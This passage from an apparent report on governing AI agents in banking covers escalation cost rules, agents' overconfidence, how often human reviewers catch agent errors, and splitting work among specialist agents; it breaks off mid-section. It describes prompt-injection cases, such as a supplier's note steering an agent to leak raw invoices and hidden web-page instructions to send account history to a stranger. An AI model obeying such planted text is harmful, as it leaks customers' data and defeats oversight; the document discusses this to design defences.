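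Code can detect a missing document or an excessive amount every time. Complaints and signs of vulnerability are harder to detect because customers seldom use those words, so a language model has to interpret what they write. The agent must escalate every such case, but the model may miss some. The bank should therefore set the model to flag doubtful messages too, and let customers ask for a person at any point.

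The agent also shouldn't be the only thing checking for these triggers, since agents in the CXBench tests often skipped required steps. In Yu and colleagues' standard set-up for those tests, the agent could prepare a form, but separate software submitted it, and only after the customer had confirmed the main details. A bank can similarly have separate software check each message and record for mandatory triggers, and let the agent raise a trigger but not cancel one.

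### A cost rule for doubtful cases

When no mandatory trigger applies, the bank has to decide how much doubt justifies the cost of a review. The decision depends on four quantities:

- *q* is the chance that the agent is wrong.
- *r* is the chance that a reviewer corrects the error.
- *L* is the loss if the error takes effect.
- *c* is the cost of one review.

If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is *q* × *L*. If a person reviews the case, the bank pays for the review and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses:

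*c* + *q* × (1 − *r*) × *L*

Review is cheaper when this is less than *q* × *L*. Subtracting the missed errors from both sides leaves the rule, which is to escalate when:

*q* × *r* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a wrong decision costs $10,000 and a review costs $60. If reviewers correct 70% of errors, the agent should escalate when its chance of being wrong exceeds:

$60 ÷ (0.7 × $10,000) = 0.86%

If reviewers correct only 30% of errors, the threshold is $60 ÷ (0.3 × $10,000) = 2%. Depending on how many errors they correct, the agent has to be right about 98% or 99% of the time before it should act alone.

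*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a simpler version of the rule, which assumes the reviewer is always right. With the same costs, it gives a threshold of 0.6%. Real reviewers make mistakes, so a bank that used this version would pay for some reviews that cost more than they save.

The rule sends fewer cases to a weak reviewer because each review corrects fewer errors, but that doesn't make it safe for the agent to act alone. Suppose the agent is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers correct 30% of its errors. If the agent acts alone, its errors cost an average of $500 a case. With review, the average is $410, made up of $60 for the review and $350 for the errors that remain. Review is cheaper, but a bank that expects to lose an average of $410 a case should probably improve its reviews or take the task away from the agent.

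### What the rule leaves out

A reviewer can also overturn a correct decision. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) accounts for this in its rule for when an agent should hand work to a stronger model. The agent escalates when its chance of being right falls below the reviewer's accuracy minus *c* ÷ *L*. If the reviewer is right 97% of the time and *c* ÷ *L* is 0.6%, the threshold is 96.4%, so the agent should escalate only when its chance of being wrong exceeds 3.6%.

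Shaikh assumes that the reviewer's accuracy is the same whether the agent was right or wrong. That is doubtful for a person who sees the agent's answer first. A bank can measure the two effects separately by adding *s*, the chance that a reviewer spoils a correct decision. The agent should then escalate when:

*q* × *r* × *L* − (1 − *q*) × *s* × *L* > *c*

With *r* at 70% and *s* at 1%, the threshold rises from 0.86% to about 2.3%. A small number of added errors matters this much because most of the cases that reach a reviewer were already right.

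The choice of *L* matters even more, and a bank may be tempted to count only its own losses. Suppose its agent wrongly refuses the Ohio bakery a loan. The bank loses $1,500 in profit, while the bakery loses $8,500 in sales because it can't replace its oven. At *r* = 0.7, the threshold is 5.7% if *L* is $1,500, but 0.86% if *L* also includes the bakery's loss. An agent with a 3% chance of being wrong would act alone in the first case and escalate in the second. The bank bears much more of the loss when it wrongly grants a loan, so if it counted only its own losses, its agent would escalate approvals more readily than refusals.

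The rule also treats every case as separate. If an update makes the agent misread one type of tax form, hundreds of decisions may be wrong for the same reason, and each may still look too safe to escalate.

### Why an agent's stated confidence can mislead

To use the rule, a bank needs an estimate of *q*. The easiest way to get one is to ask the agent how confident it is. The answer is useful as a probability only if the agent is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a calibrated agent is right in 95% of the cases where it says it is 95% confident.

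An agent needs discrimination as well as calibration. Discrimination is the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Suppose an agent is wrong in 3% of cases and reports 97% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but the bank can't use its confidence to choose which cases to review.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 100 difficult programming tasks. After an agent finished a task, another agent using the same model inspected the work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

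| Model | Average estimate | Tasks actually solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates were also poor at separating successes from failures. When one success and one failure were picked at random, the success had the higher estimate only 51% to 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Estimates made before the work began were slightly better on this measure, although the difference could be due to chance. One explanation is that finished work looks plausible, so the model's estimate reflects the difficulty of the task less.

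Telling the inspecting agent to look for faults reduced its overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. With GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad work by about the same amount, so it didn't help identify the failures.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that newer models were noticeably better calibrated. Discrimination, a model's ability to tell its correct answers from its mistakes, generally improved in simulated customer service but not noticeably in a test of general research tasks, and some of the latest models were worse. A bank therefore can't assume that a newer model will be better at picking out its own mistakes.

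An agent's tools can also make it overconfident. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found this effect with tools that gather evidence, such as web search, whose results can be unreliable. A credit agent that searches for news about a borrower may become more confident after finding several articles, even if they are about another company.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict the outcomes of tasks that included loan applications, then choose whether to act on each prediction or escalate. They inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. This estimate was too high in 66% of 304 combinations of model and test condition. The models also differed greatly in how readily they escalated. When told how accurate a prediction was likely to be, GPT-5-mini escalated half of its cases at about 53% accuracy, while GPT-5-nano did so at about 91%. If a bank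 replaced one with the other, its reviewers' workload could change sharply even though its written policy stayed the same.

Some models made better choices when told that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating. At that ratio, a model should escalate whenever its accuracy is below 75%. The instruction raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices from 65% to 76%, and to 87% when the model also reasoned for longer. For the small model Qwen3.5-9B, the instruction alone made almost no difference.

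The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B to calculate the expected cost before choosing. It made almost no mistakes when the prompt stated how accurate its prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, it made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, but did the rest of the arithmetic correctly. This suggests a bank should leave the calculation to ordinary code and take *q* from its own records of the agent's errors.

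Those records also let the bank correct the agent's stated confidence. Suppose staff check 2,000 past cases in which the agent said it was 99.5% confident and find 30 errors. The real error rate is 30 ÷ 2,000 = 1.5%, three times what the agent's confidence implied. If reviewers correct 70% of errors, the threshold is 0.86% and these cases should go to a person, but if reviewers correct only 30%, the threshold is 2% and they should not.

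*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) supports this approach. Agents' stated confidence was useful for ranking cases but too high to use as a probability without correction. The correction can't improve the ranking because cases with the same stated confidence get the same corrected probability.

Other methods may give better signals. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) estimates the chance of success from the agent's whole trajectory instead of its final output alone. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains a model by rewarding it when its confidence matches the result. In simple text-based environments, the agent learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which of several attempts at the same task would fail. At a bank, such an agent might learn that applications from new companies are difficult without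 knowing which ones it had misjudged.

### Precision and recall

A bank can judge its triggers by two measures. Precision is the share of escalated cases that needed a person. Recall is the share of cases needing a person that the agent escalated. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 loan applications and gets 40 wrong. It escalates 100 applications, including 30 of the wrong ones:

precision = 30 ÷ 100 = 30%

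recall = 30 ÷ 40 = 75%

The other ten wrong decisions take effect without review. Escalating everything would raise recall to 100%, but precision would fall to 4%.

Escalation triggers can save money even when their precision is low. With the earlier figures, sending one real error to a reviewer saves an average of $7,000 (0.7 × $10,000), which pays for 116 reviews. A manager who sees that reviewers agree with the agent in 95 of every 100 escalated cases might conclude that the triggers are too sensitive, even though they are saving the bank money.

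An escalation rule can have high precision and still miss most of an agent's errors. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), an agent investigated 60 cases and got 21 wrong. The researchers then applied a rule that escalated a case if the agent contradicted a fairly confident score from a conventional fraud model. The rule escalated two cases, both of them errors, so its precision was 100% but its recall was about 10% (2 of 21). These results may overstate how well the rule works, because the researchers designed it after looking at the same 60 cases. The fraud model alone got 43 cases right, compared with the agent's 39.

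Missing information causes a different kind of failure, because the agent has to notice the gap before it can ask about it. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 software and database tasks, each with three to five essential facts removed, blurred or contradicted. The agents could ask a simulated person for help. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps, and 54% of its questions were relevant. It completed 39% of the tasks, compared with 91% when it had all the information. GPT-5.3-Codex resolved only 14% of the gaps and completed 5% of the tasks, compared with 86% when it had all the information.

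Most of the gaps became visible only during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the task but not explore the database, it resolved 11% of them. So a bank won't catch every gap by checking for required documents at the start. The bakery's file may be complete, and the agent may discover only on page 20 of the accounts that two companies have the same name, so it has to be able to stop and ask at that point.

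Trinh and colleagues combine precision and recall with equal weight in a single score. Equal weighting is reasonable for a programmer who doesn't want constant interruptions, but it would suit a bank poorly when a missed error costs $10,000 and an unnecessary review costs $60. More encouragingly, training a smaller model on a version of this score improved both its questions and its success rate, and the improvement carried over between software and database tasks.

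### A small test on UK conduct rules

*Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI* (Sarkar, September 2026) directly tests escalation in financial compliance. Its system, REGLLM, answers questions about the Financial Conduct Authority's rules. The agent can search the rules, cite one, give an answer or escalate. If an answer cites no rule, a guardrail written in ordinary code blocks it and sends the question to a person.

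Each task has a label showing whether the agent should escalate it. Sarkar generated the questions and labels from templates, and no compliance professional checked them. The questions labeled for escalation either asked for things like tax planning, a legal opinion or a guarantee, or cited rules that don't exist.

The first test used 12 tasks and a simple program that matched words, with no language model. Adding the guardrail had these effects:

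| Measure | Without the guardrail | With the guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation recall | 0 | 0.67 |
| Escalation precision | 0 | 0.67 |
| Unsafe actions | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Tasks completed successfully | 0.08 | 0.25 |

Sarkar then ran a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, twice on the same eight tasks with the same settings. Before extra training, its escalation recall was 1.0 in the first run and 0.5 in the second. Training it to give better answers appeared to lower recall to 0.5 in the first run and raise it to 1.0 in the second. Training aimed at escalation, which Sarkar tried only in the second run, made no measurable difference.

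The guardrail never fired in either run. The model cited a rule every time it answered, so its answers always passed the check. When it failed to escalate, it rarely reached a final answer that the guardrail could block. A citation is also weak evidence that the agent should answer instead of escalating. An agent could promise a client a guaranteed return, cite a real rule about investment advice and still pass the check.

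These samples are too small to show how well the system works. Under Sarkar's settings, a quarter of the tasks needed escalation, which means three in the first test and two in each of the others. A recall of 0.67 means the system caught two of those three, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 99%. The two model runs differ by a single task. The first test shows that the guardrail can stop some bad answers from a very weak program, since unsafe actions fell from four to one, but a bank can learn almost nothing from it about a capable agent.

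Sarkar rightly presents the variation between runs as the main finding. The loan experiment by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju and the HiL-Bench tests are much larger, but they don't fill the gap, because the loan experiment treats a past lender's decision as the correct answer and HiL-Bench covers programming and database work. A stronger test would use several hundred real cases, with compliance staff independently labelling which ones need a person.

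### Doubtful results and missing results

Szpruch and colleagues use "escalate" for cases where an agent has a possible result but can't confirm it with enough confidence, and "abstain" for cases where it reaches no result within its permitted number of steps. Both kinds of case go to a person, but the person needs different information in each.

| | Escalate | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Example | The agent calculates the bakery's debt ratio as 2.40 and the calculator gets 1.20 | The agent can't calculate a ratio because half the accounts are unreadable |
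| What the reviewer needs | The proposed result, the check that failed, the source of each figure and any evidence against the result | What the agent searched, what it found, what is missing and why it stopped |
| The reviewer's task | Confirm, correct or reject the result | Investigate the case, possibly from the beginning |

The second task usually takes longer, so the bank should estimate its cost separately. If a full investigation costs $300 and the bank budgets $60 for every case, it will have too few reviewers.

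Distinguishing abstentions from escalations also helps the bank find faults. In Szpruch and colleagues' scheme, more abstentions suggest the cases have become harder or the agent has too few steps. More escalations suggest its results have become harder to verify, perhaps because the model or the data has changed. Their credit memo example blurs the distinction. The system records an escalation if the agent retrieves unsuitable accounts, although the agent hasn't yet calculated or drafted anything for a reviewer to confirm.

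The software must also give the agent a way to return no result. If a form requires a debt ratio before the case can move on, the agent may guess, and the reviewer will see a doubtful number where there should have been a blank.

### When reviewers can't keep up

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 applications a day and escalates 12% of them, but the bank's staff can review only 100 a day. The backlog grows by 20 applications a day. After 20 working days, 400 applications are waiting, and a newly escalated one takes four days to reach a reviewer.

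*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes this delay in the decision to escalate. Each escalated case adds the cost of a review and may make later cases wait longer. If the extra waiting costs $80, *c* rises from $60 to $140, and the threshold at *r* = 0.7 rises from 0.86% to 2%. The agent then handles more of the mildly doubtful cases itself until the queue shortens.

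In their model, the queue has a maximum length, and once it is full the system has to give the language model's answer without review. A bank shouldn't copy this for mandatory triggers. The agent still has no authority to exceed its loan limit when the queue is full, so the software should hold the application. The Ohio bank still has to meet the 30-day deadline for its decision, so it may have to stop sending the agent new applications until its staff catch up.

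When reviewers have time for only some of the doubtful cases, they should start with those where review has the highest expected benefit for the time it takes, which aren't always those with the highest *q*. Reviewing a $1,000 decision with a 20% chance of error has an expected benefit of 0.2 × 0.7 × $1,000 = $140. Reviewing a $50,000 decision with a 2% chance of error has an expected benefit of $700, so it should go first if the two reviews take equally long. Reviewers also differ in skill and available time. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) describes a method for assigning fraud cases to individual reviewers that accounts for both.

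A bank that reviews only the doubtful cases won't see the agent's other mistakes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) describes fraud teams that examine only a small share of transactions, such as the most difficult 5%. If an agent is confidently wrong about a type of loan, it never escalates those loans, and the bank never learns that its estimate of *q* is too low. Saketos and colleagues reduce this problem by first assuming that the agent is unreliable at every level of confidence, then relaxing that assumption as completed reviews provide evidence. They tested the method on mathematics and medical questions and assumed that the experts were always right. A bank can also send reviewers a random sample of the cases the agent handled alone.

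Reviewing that sample also takes time, so the bank has to include it when deciding how many reviewers it needs. If the queue keeps growing, the bank should hire more reviewers or narrow the agent's scope. Raising the threshold again each month would shorten the queue, but it would let through errors that were worth reviewing.

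## How well does human review catch an agent's errors?

Whether a bank gains by escalating a case depends on *r*, the chance that a reviewer corrects the agent's error. The 70% and 30% in the last section were only examples. In two experiments, people who were shown bad agent actions stopped between 14% and 76% of them. Neither experiment took place in a bank, and there are still no good measurements of *r* for staff who review credit or money-laundering decisions.

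### Evidence from finance

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop a biased AI from discriminating. The study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), recruited 1,411 people in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources. Each banker made twelve choices, each between two loan applicants. The applicants had earlier received about €4.30 in a game, seen it triple and decided how much to repay. The bankers earned money from those repayments.

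Some participants decided alone, while others saw an AI's grades for each applicant. The grades came either from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality or from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned users of the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning didn't work. Participants without AI favoured women, while those with the generic model favoured men and discriminated against Italians. Yet even when the AI's advice clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, as opposed to automation bias, a tendency to defer to it.

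Even a weak influence from the AI can distort the results if it always favors the same group. Suppose a bank's staff would otherwise lend equally to men and women, and the AI's influence raises men's share of the loans to 55%. Men then get 22% more loans than women, even if the staff often disagree with the AI.

The AI in this experiment was a conventional statistical model, and the bankers had no files to investigate. The results show that bias can get past professionals, but they don't measure how many individual mistakes a loan officer would catch.

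Interviews suggest that human review helps most in unusual cases. For *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 experts on German consumer lending. Lenders' software rates each application green, yellow or red, and a risk analyst reviews the yellow ones largely independently. One adviser described a couple living on a severance payment until a pension began ten months later. The software registered no income, but a person could see that the money would last. But the adviser had also seen colleagues turn down a sound customer because an earlier borrower in the same industry had defaulted.

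The evidence on money-laundering review is thinner. In *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022), an investigator says of a model's low, medium or high label, "This influences me quite a bit". *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021) reports that the analysts who work through alerts generally don't assess the quality of the models' output. Separate quality-assurance staff do that, so a bank can have a person review every alert without that person checking the model.

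### Approving an agent's actions

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested people who approve an agent's actions one at a time. In one example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Malicious instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called "report". The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are allowed, so the request looks harmless.

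Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe. Each person used one of four screens.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
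| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence or two | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. Stating the effect for them may have helped further, but with 20 people per screen the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

Better information also made reviewers slightly more likely to block legitimate requests, which matters when unsafe ones are rare. If an agent proposed 1,000 payments and 10 were unsafe, reviewers at the rates in the last row would stop seven or eight of the unsafe payments and block about 140 legitimate ones.

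A larger test had a worse result. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers using the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

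An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 it missed, so using both would have blocked 943. A bank that adds human approval after a good automatic check may therefore gain very little, because *r* has to be measured on the errors the check misses. Anthropic was promoting the automatic check as a replacement for manual approval, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

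The rarity of bad requests may explain part of the gap between the two experiments. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for particular objects. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Errors will usually be rare for a bank's reviewers, as they were for Anthropic's testers.

### Why reviewers miss errors

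Expertise gives reviewers only limited protection against deferring to AI errors. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an education experiment, tutors gave the wrong answer 66% of the time when the AI's label was wrong, compared with 76% for lay participants. People who saw no AI suggestion made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions.

Fatigue has a different cause. A reviewer who has approved 200 correct requests reasonably expects the next one to be correct too, and checking it delays the work. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, and many stop looking at them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or deadlines,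 so a bank shouldn't treat a long run of them as proof that an agent should be given more freedom.

Summaries can hide errors even from an attentive reviewer, like the loan officer in Section 1 who never learned about the broken oven. Software that flags dangers has the same weakness. The monitor behind Hossain and colleagues' best screen found 89% of violations in a separate test, and a reviewer who relied on its summary would be unlikely to notice the other 11%.

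Time pressure causes human reviewers to make errors even when no AI is involved. The Superior Court of Los Angeles receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments on consumer debts, in which the creditor wins because the debtor hasn't responded. Court staff have about four minutes to review each case, which averages 55 pages. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 approved cases and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, and that the court should have reduced the amount in another 10%.

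Fear of blame can also discourage a reviewer from disagreeing with the agent. If a loan officer follows the agent and the loan fails, the officer can point to the recommendation. An officer who overrides the agent and turns out to be wrong takes the blame alone, and so may have little practical freedom to refuse, even with full authority to do so. Züger and colleagues found that staff who fear serious consequences for a wrong decision may be less willing to depart from the software's advice.

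### Does oversight make flawed systems acceptable?

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that requiring human review can do harm. Green examined 41 policies and found that they assume people can correct an algorithm's mistakes, although most research suggests they can't do so reliably. Having a reviewer still reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a system it would otherwise have to fix or reject. When the system fails, blame falls on the employee who approved its output instead of the leaders who chose it.

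In experiments by Green and Yiling Chen, lay people used risk scores to make predictions about criminal defendants and loan applicants. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) lists the three tests they proposed. People should predict more accurately with the algorithm than without it, judge its accuracy correctly, and use it without racial or other bias. According to Green, the scores could improve predictions, but people were usually wrong about when to depart from them and showed racial bias in using them.

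Green's best example is a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing because they could overrule it. The court also defended the sentence in that case by saying the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score can improve sentences only by influencing them, and a judge's power to overrule the score doesn't show whether that influence is good.

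The argument applies to a bank that defends a weak lending agent by pointing to the officer who signs each refusal. As in the *SCHUFA* case, the signature is weak evidence of who made the decision. The argument about blame applies less well in Britain, where regulators can pursue the senior manager responsible for lending. Inside the bank, though, the loan officer may still be the easiest person to discipline.

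Green wants to keep people involved in decisions, but would require an agency to show that its form of oversight works before using an algorithm. The public would also have to approve the plan. A bank could adopt the first requirement by having its second line of defence test the agent and its reviewers together.

### What improves review

Worledge and colleagues randomly divided 66 law students into two groups and had them check debt cases like those in Los Angeles. One group received an AI assistant's recommendation on each legal requirement, with links to the passages behind it. That group was 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26% faster than the other. Its members followed some wrong advice but caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and they were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of seven requirements.

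This is the best reply to Green, and debt files resemble loan files. But the study included too few of the most serious errors to show how much the assistant helps catch them. In reviews of cases that should have failed outright, the students rejected 8 of 11 without the assistant and 9 of 11 with it. They also had up to ten minutes per case, far longer than court staff have.

The assistant's links probably helped because students could check a fact faster than they could find it. Other ways of explaining an AI's output are less useful. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found no significant change in accuracy or reliance when people predicting income or reoffending also received a language model's analysis. In the FCA's *Credit where credit is due*, an experiment with consumers, listing the data behind a credit decision made wrong inputs harder to spot but helped people challenge faulty logic,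 according to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*.

Banks can also change how reviewers work:

- **Deciding first.** The reviewer records a decision before seeing the agent's. In a 2021 experiment on choosing healthier meals, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that this and similar designs reduced over-reliance, although people disliked them. The loan officer must also start from the original file, because a decision based on the agent's summary isn't independent. This takes longer, so a bank may want to reserve it for serious cases and a random sample of others.
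- **Planted errors.** The bank inserts known mistakes and tells reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short periods with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding them once they became rare again. That was a visual search task, and nobody has shown the same benefit for loan files. The software must ensure that a planted error can never take effect.
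- **Reviewing samples.** A second person examines some finished cases slowly. The Los Angeles audit found defects this way, with three people checking each case for about 14 minutes. If 1% of cases are wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one error, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. The review comes too late for those customers unless the bank can reverse the decision.
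- **Required reasons.** Gaudeul and colleagues' fuller report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), recommends letting users justify overrides and giving them clearer guidance on when to override. If only overrides need a reason, agreeing becomes the quicker choice. A bank should ask for reasons both ways, with a page reference to the original file. Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that students in a flight simulation made fewer automation errors when they had to account for their accuracy, but this doesn't show that a text box has the same effect.
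- **Workload limits.** The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study supports limiting how many approvals a person handles in a row. It doesn't show where the limit should be, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others.

Telling reviewers to distrust the agent is a poor substitute for these changes. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted despite both training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns of the opposite problem, in which reviewers start to discount good advice.

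### Approving actions or monitoring them

A bank can ask people to approve each action or to watch the agent and intervene.

| | Approval before action | Monitoring during action |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The agent waits, so a slow reviewer delays the customer | The agent continues, so a slow monitor allows more harm |
| Volume | The work grows with every action | One person can watch totals and unusual patterns |
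| Reversibility | Suits actions that the bank can't undo | Suits actions that the bank can undo before they cause harm |
| Common failure | The reviewer approves out of habit | The monitor notices too late |

With the best screen Hossain and colleagues tested, reviewers needed 33 seconds per approval request. At that rate, checking 20,000 actions a day would take 184 hours, or 23 people working eight-hour days without a break.

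Monitoring costs less, but people find it hard to stay alert when nothing happens. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the crash. A reviewer can also get an alert about an instant payment too late to stop it.

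The bank can use software to reduce the number of requests that reach a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a reviewer, taking into account how much harm an action could do and whether it can be undone. At the bakery's bank, a person might approve a large payment to a new supplier, while a monitor watches cuts to credit card limits. The bank could announce each cut a week before it takes effect to give the monitor time to find a mistake before the bakery's card is declined.

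*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes another option, which is to approve the agent's plan once instead of every step. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. The higher rate suggests that they read the plans, though they may reject them for reasons unrelated to safety. An approved plan to "pay the outstanding invoices" would still cover a forged invoice that the agent finds later, so the payment needs its own check.

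### Measuring whether review is real

The override rate is the easiest measure to collect, but it is easy to misread. Suppose an agent gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong. Two reviewers each check all 1,000 decisions and override 50.

| | Wrong decisions corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Reviewer B | 5 | 45 | 90 |

Both reviewers have an override rate of 5%, but reviewer B leaves more errors than the agent would have made alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). The bank needs to measure both, which requires knowing which decisions were right. A minimum override rate would make matters worse, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting good applications.

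The bank knows the right answer for each planted error, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. If every planted mistake is a missing signature, reviewers will learn to look for signatures. Small tests are also imprecise. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 planted errors scores 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The bank should also include correct cases that look suspicious, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

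Review times and records of which documents staff opened can reveal an approval made in three seconds without looking at the file, but not whether someone who kept the file open for ten minutes read it. Successful complaints reveal real errors, but customers rarely complain when the bank approves a loan it should have refused.

The bank can measure the agent's influence directly by giving the same past cases to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers and showing only one group the agent's recommendation. Suppose the agent wrongly recommended refusing 100 loans. If reviewers without the recommendation refuse 20 of them and those with it refuse 60, the recommendation led to 40 more wrong refusals. The test needs a reliable answer for each case, and reviewers who know that no customer is waiting may take more care than usual.

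## How does dividing work among specialist agents help governance?

Reviewers miss many of an agent's errors, so a bank needs systems in which fewer errors can do harm and staff can trace the ones that do. Supporters of specialist agents say that dividing the work should narrow each agent's permissions, give testers clearer targets, separate preparing a decision from approving it, make faults easier to locate, let the bank replace one part without reapproving the rest, and let it reuse evidence from earlier validation. Most of these benefits come from dividing the system into modules. Many modules can be ordinary software, so few of the benefits require more than one agent.

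### Permissions and separate memories

Suppose the bakery's bank lets one general agent read four kinds of data (customers' documents, account records, fraud files and web pages) and take three actions (changing a record, emailing a customer and releasing a payment). Any kind of data could influence any action, so there are 4 × 3 = 12 routes by which a misreading or a malicious document could cause harm.

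The bank could instead split the work among three agents and have ordinary code release payments. The first agent reads documents and web pages but cannot change records, email customers or release payments. The second, a fraud agent, reads account records and fraud files and can change records. The third reads account records and emails customers. That leaves 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 direct routes through an agent from a source it reads to an action it can take.

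A single agent can get part of this benefit if software changes its permissions at each step, for example by disabling email while it reads a web page. But the page's text stays in the agent's memory, so a hidden instruction to send the account history to a stranger could still take effect after email is enabled again. For the same reason, an agent that both investigates a customer and writes to that customer could reveal confidential information about the investigation.

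The best reason to use separate agents is to give them separate memories. Separate memories work only if the agents pass each other limited data, such as a revenue figure and a page number. If the first agent sends the third a free-text summary, the summary can contain a hidden instruction that the first agent read.

### Tests, faults and replacements

Dividing work among specialist agents gives a bank narrower tasks that are easier to test. If an agent only extracts last year's revenue from tax returns, the bank can test it on 500 returns that staff have already checked, because each return has one right answer. Assessing a whole loan application is harder to test because two good underwriters may disagree. The same 500 returns would be a weaker guide to how a general agent performs in live work. By the time it reaches the tax return, its memory holds everything it has read so far, which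 may change how it reads the return. A specialist that starts each task with an empty memory works in conditions much closer to the test.

Szpruch and colleagues argue that modules also help a bank find the cause of a failure. If the bank doesn't know the cause, it can only tighten controls across the whole system, by adding approvals or reducing autonomy. Suppose a credit memo puts the bakery's earnings at 2.40 times its loan payments when the correct figure is 1.20. If the log shows that the extraction module passed on an earnings figure twice as large as the one in the accounts, the bank knows which module to fix.

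Other failures are harder to trace because several agents each exaggerate a little and none is plainly wrong. For example, one agent may write that trading "has recovered", a second may describe cash flow as "strong", and a third may recommend the loan. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) found that identifying the responsible agent and the decisive step is often subtle and takes people significant effort. Adding agents can therefore make faults harder to locate. Staff need each handover to contain something they can check, such as a number with its source and date. A single agent that calls separate tools can leave the same kind of record.

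Modules made of ordinary code are the easiest to replace. If the module is a calculator, the bank can run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 cases and compare every answer. A new extraction agent is harder to check because it may match the old one's accuracy and still behave differently. Suppose both agents get 97% of figures right. The old agent left the other 3% blank, which sent those cases to a person, but the new one guesses, so wrong figures reach the credit memo. The bank can avoid reapproving the whole system, but it has to retest the modules that use the new agent's output.

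### A second agent as checker

Using one agent to prepare a decision and another to check it resembles the banker's maker-checker control. How much it helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes:

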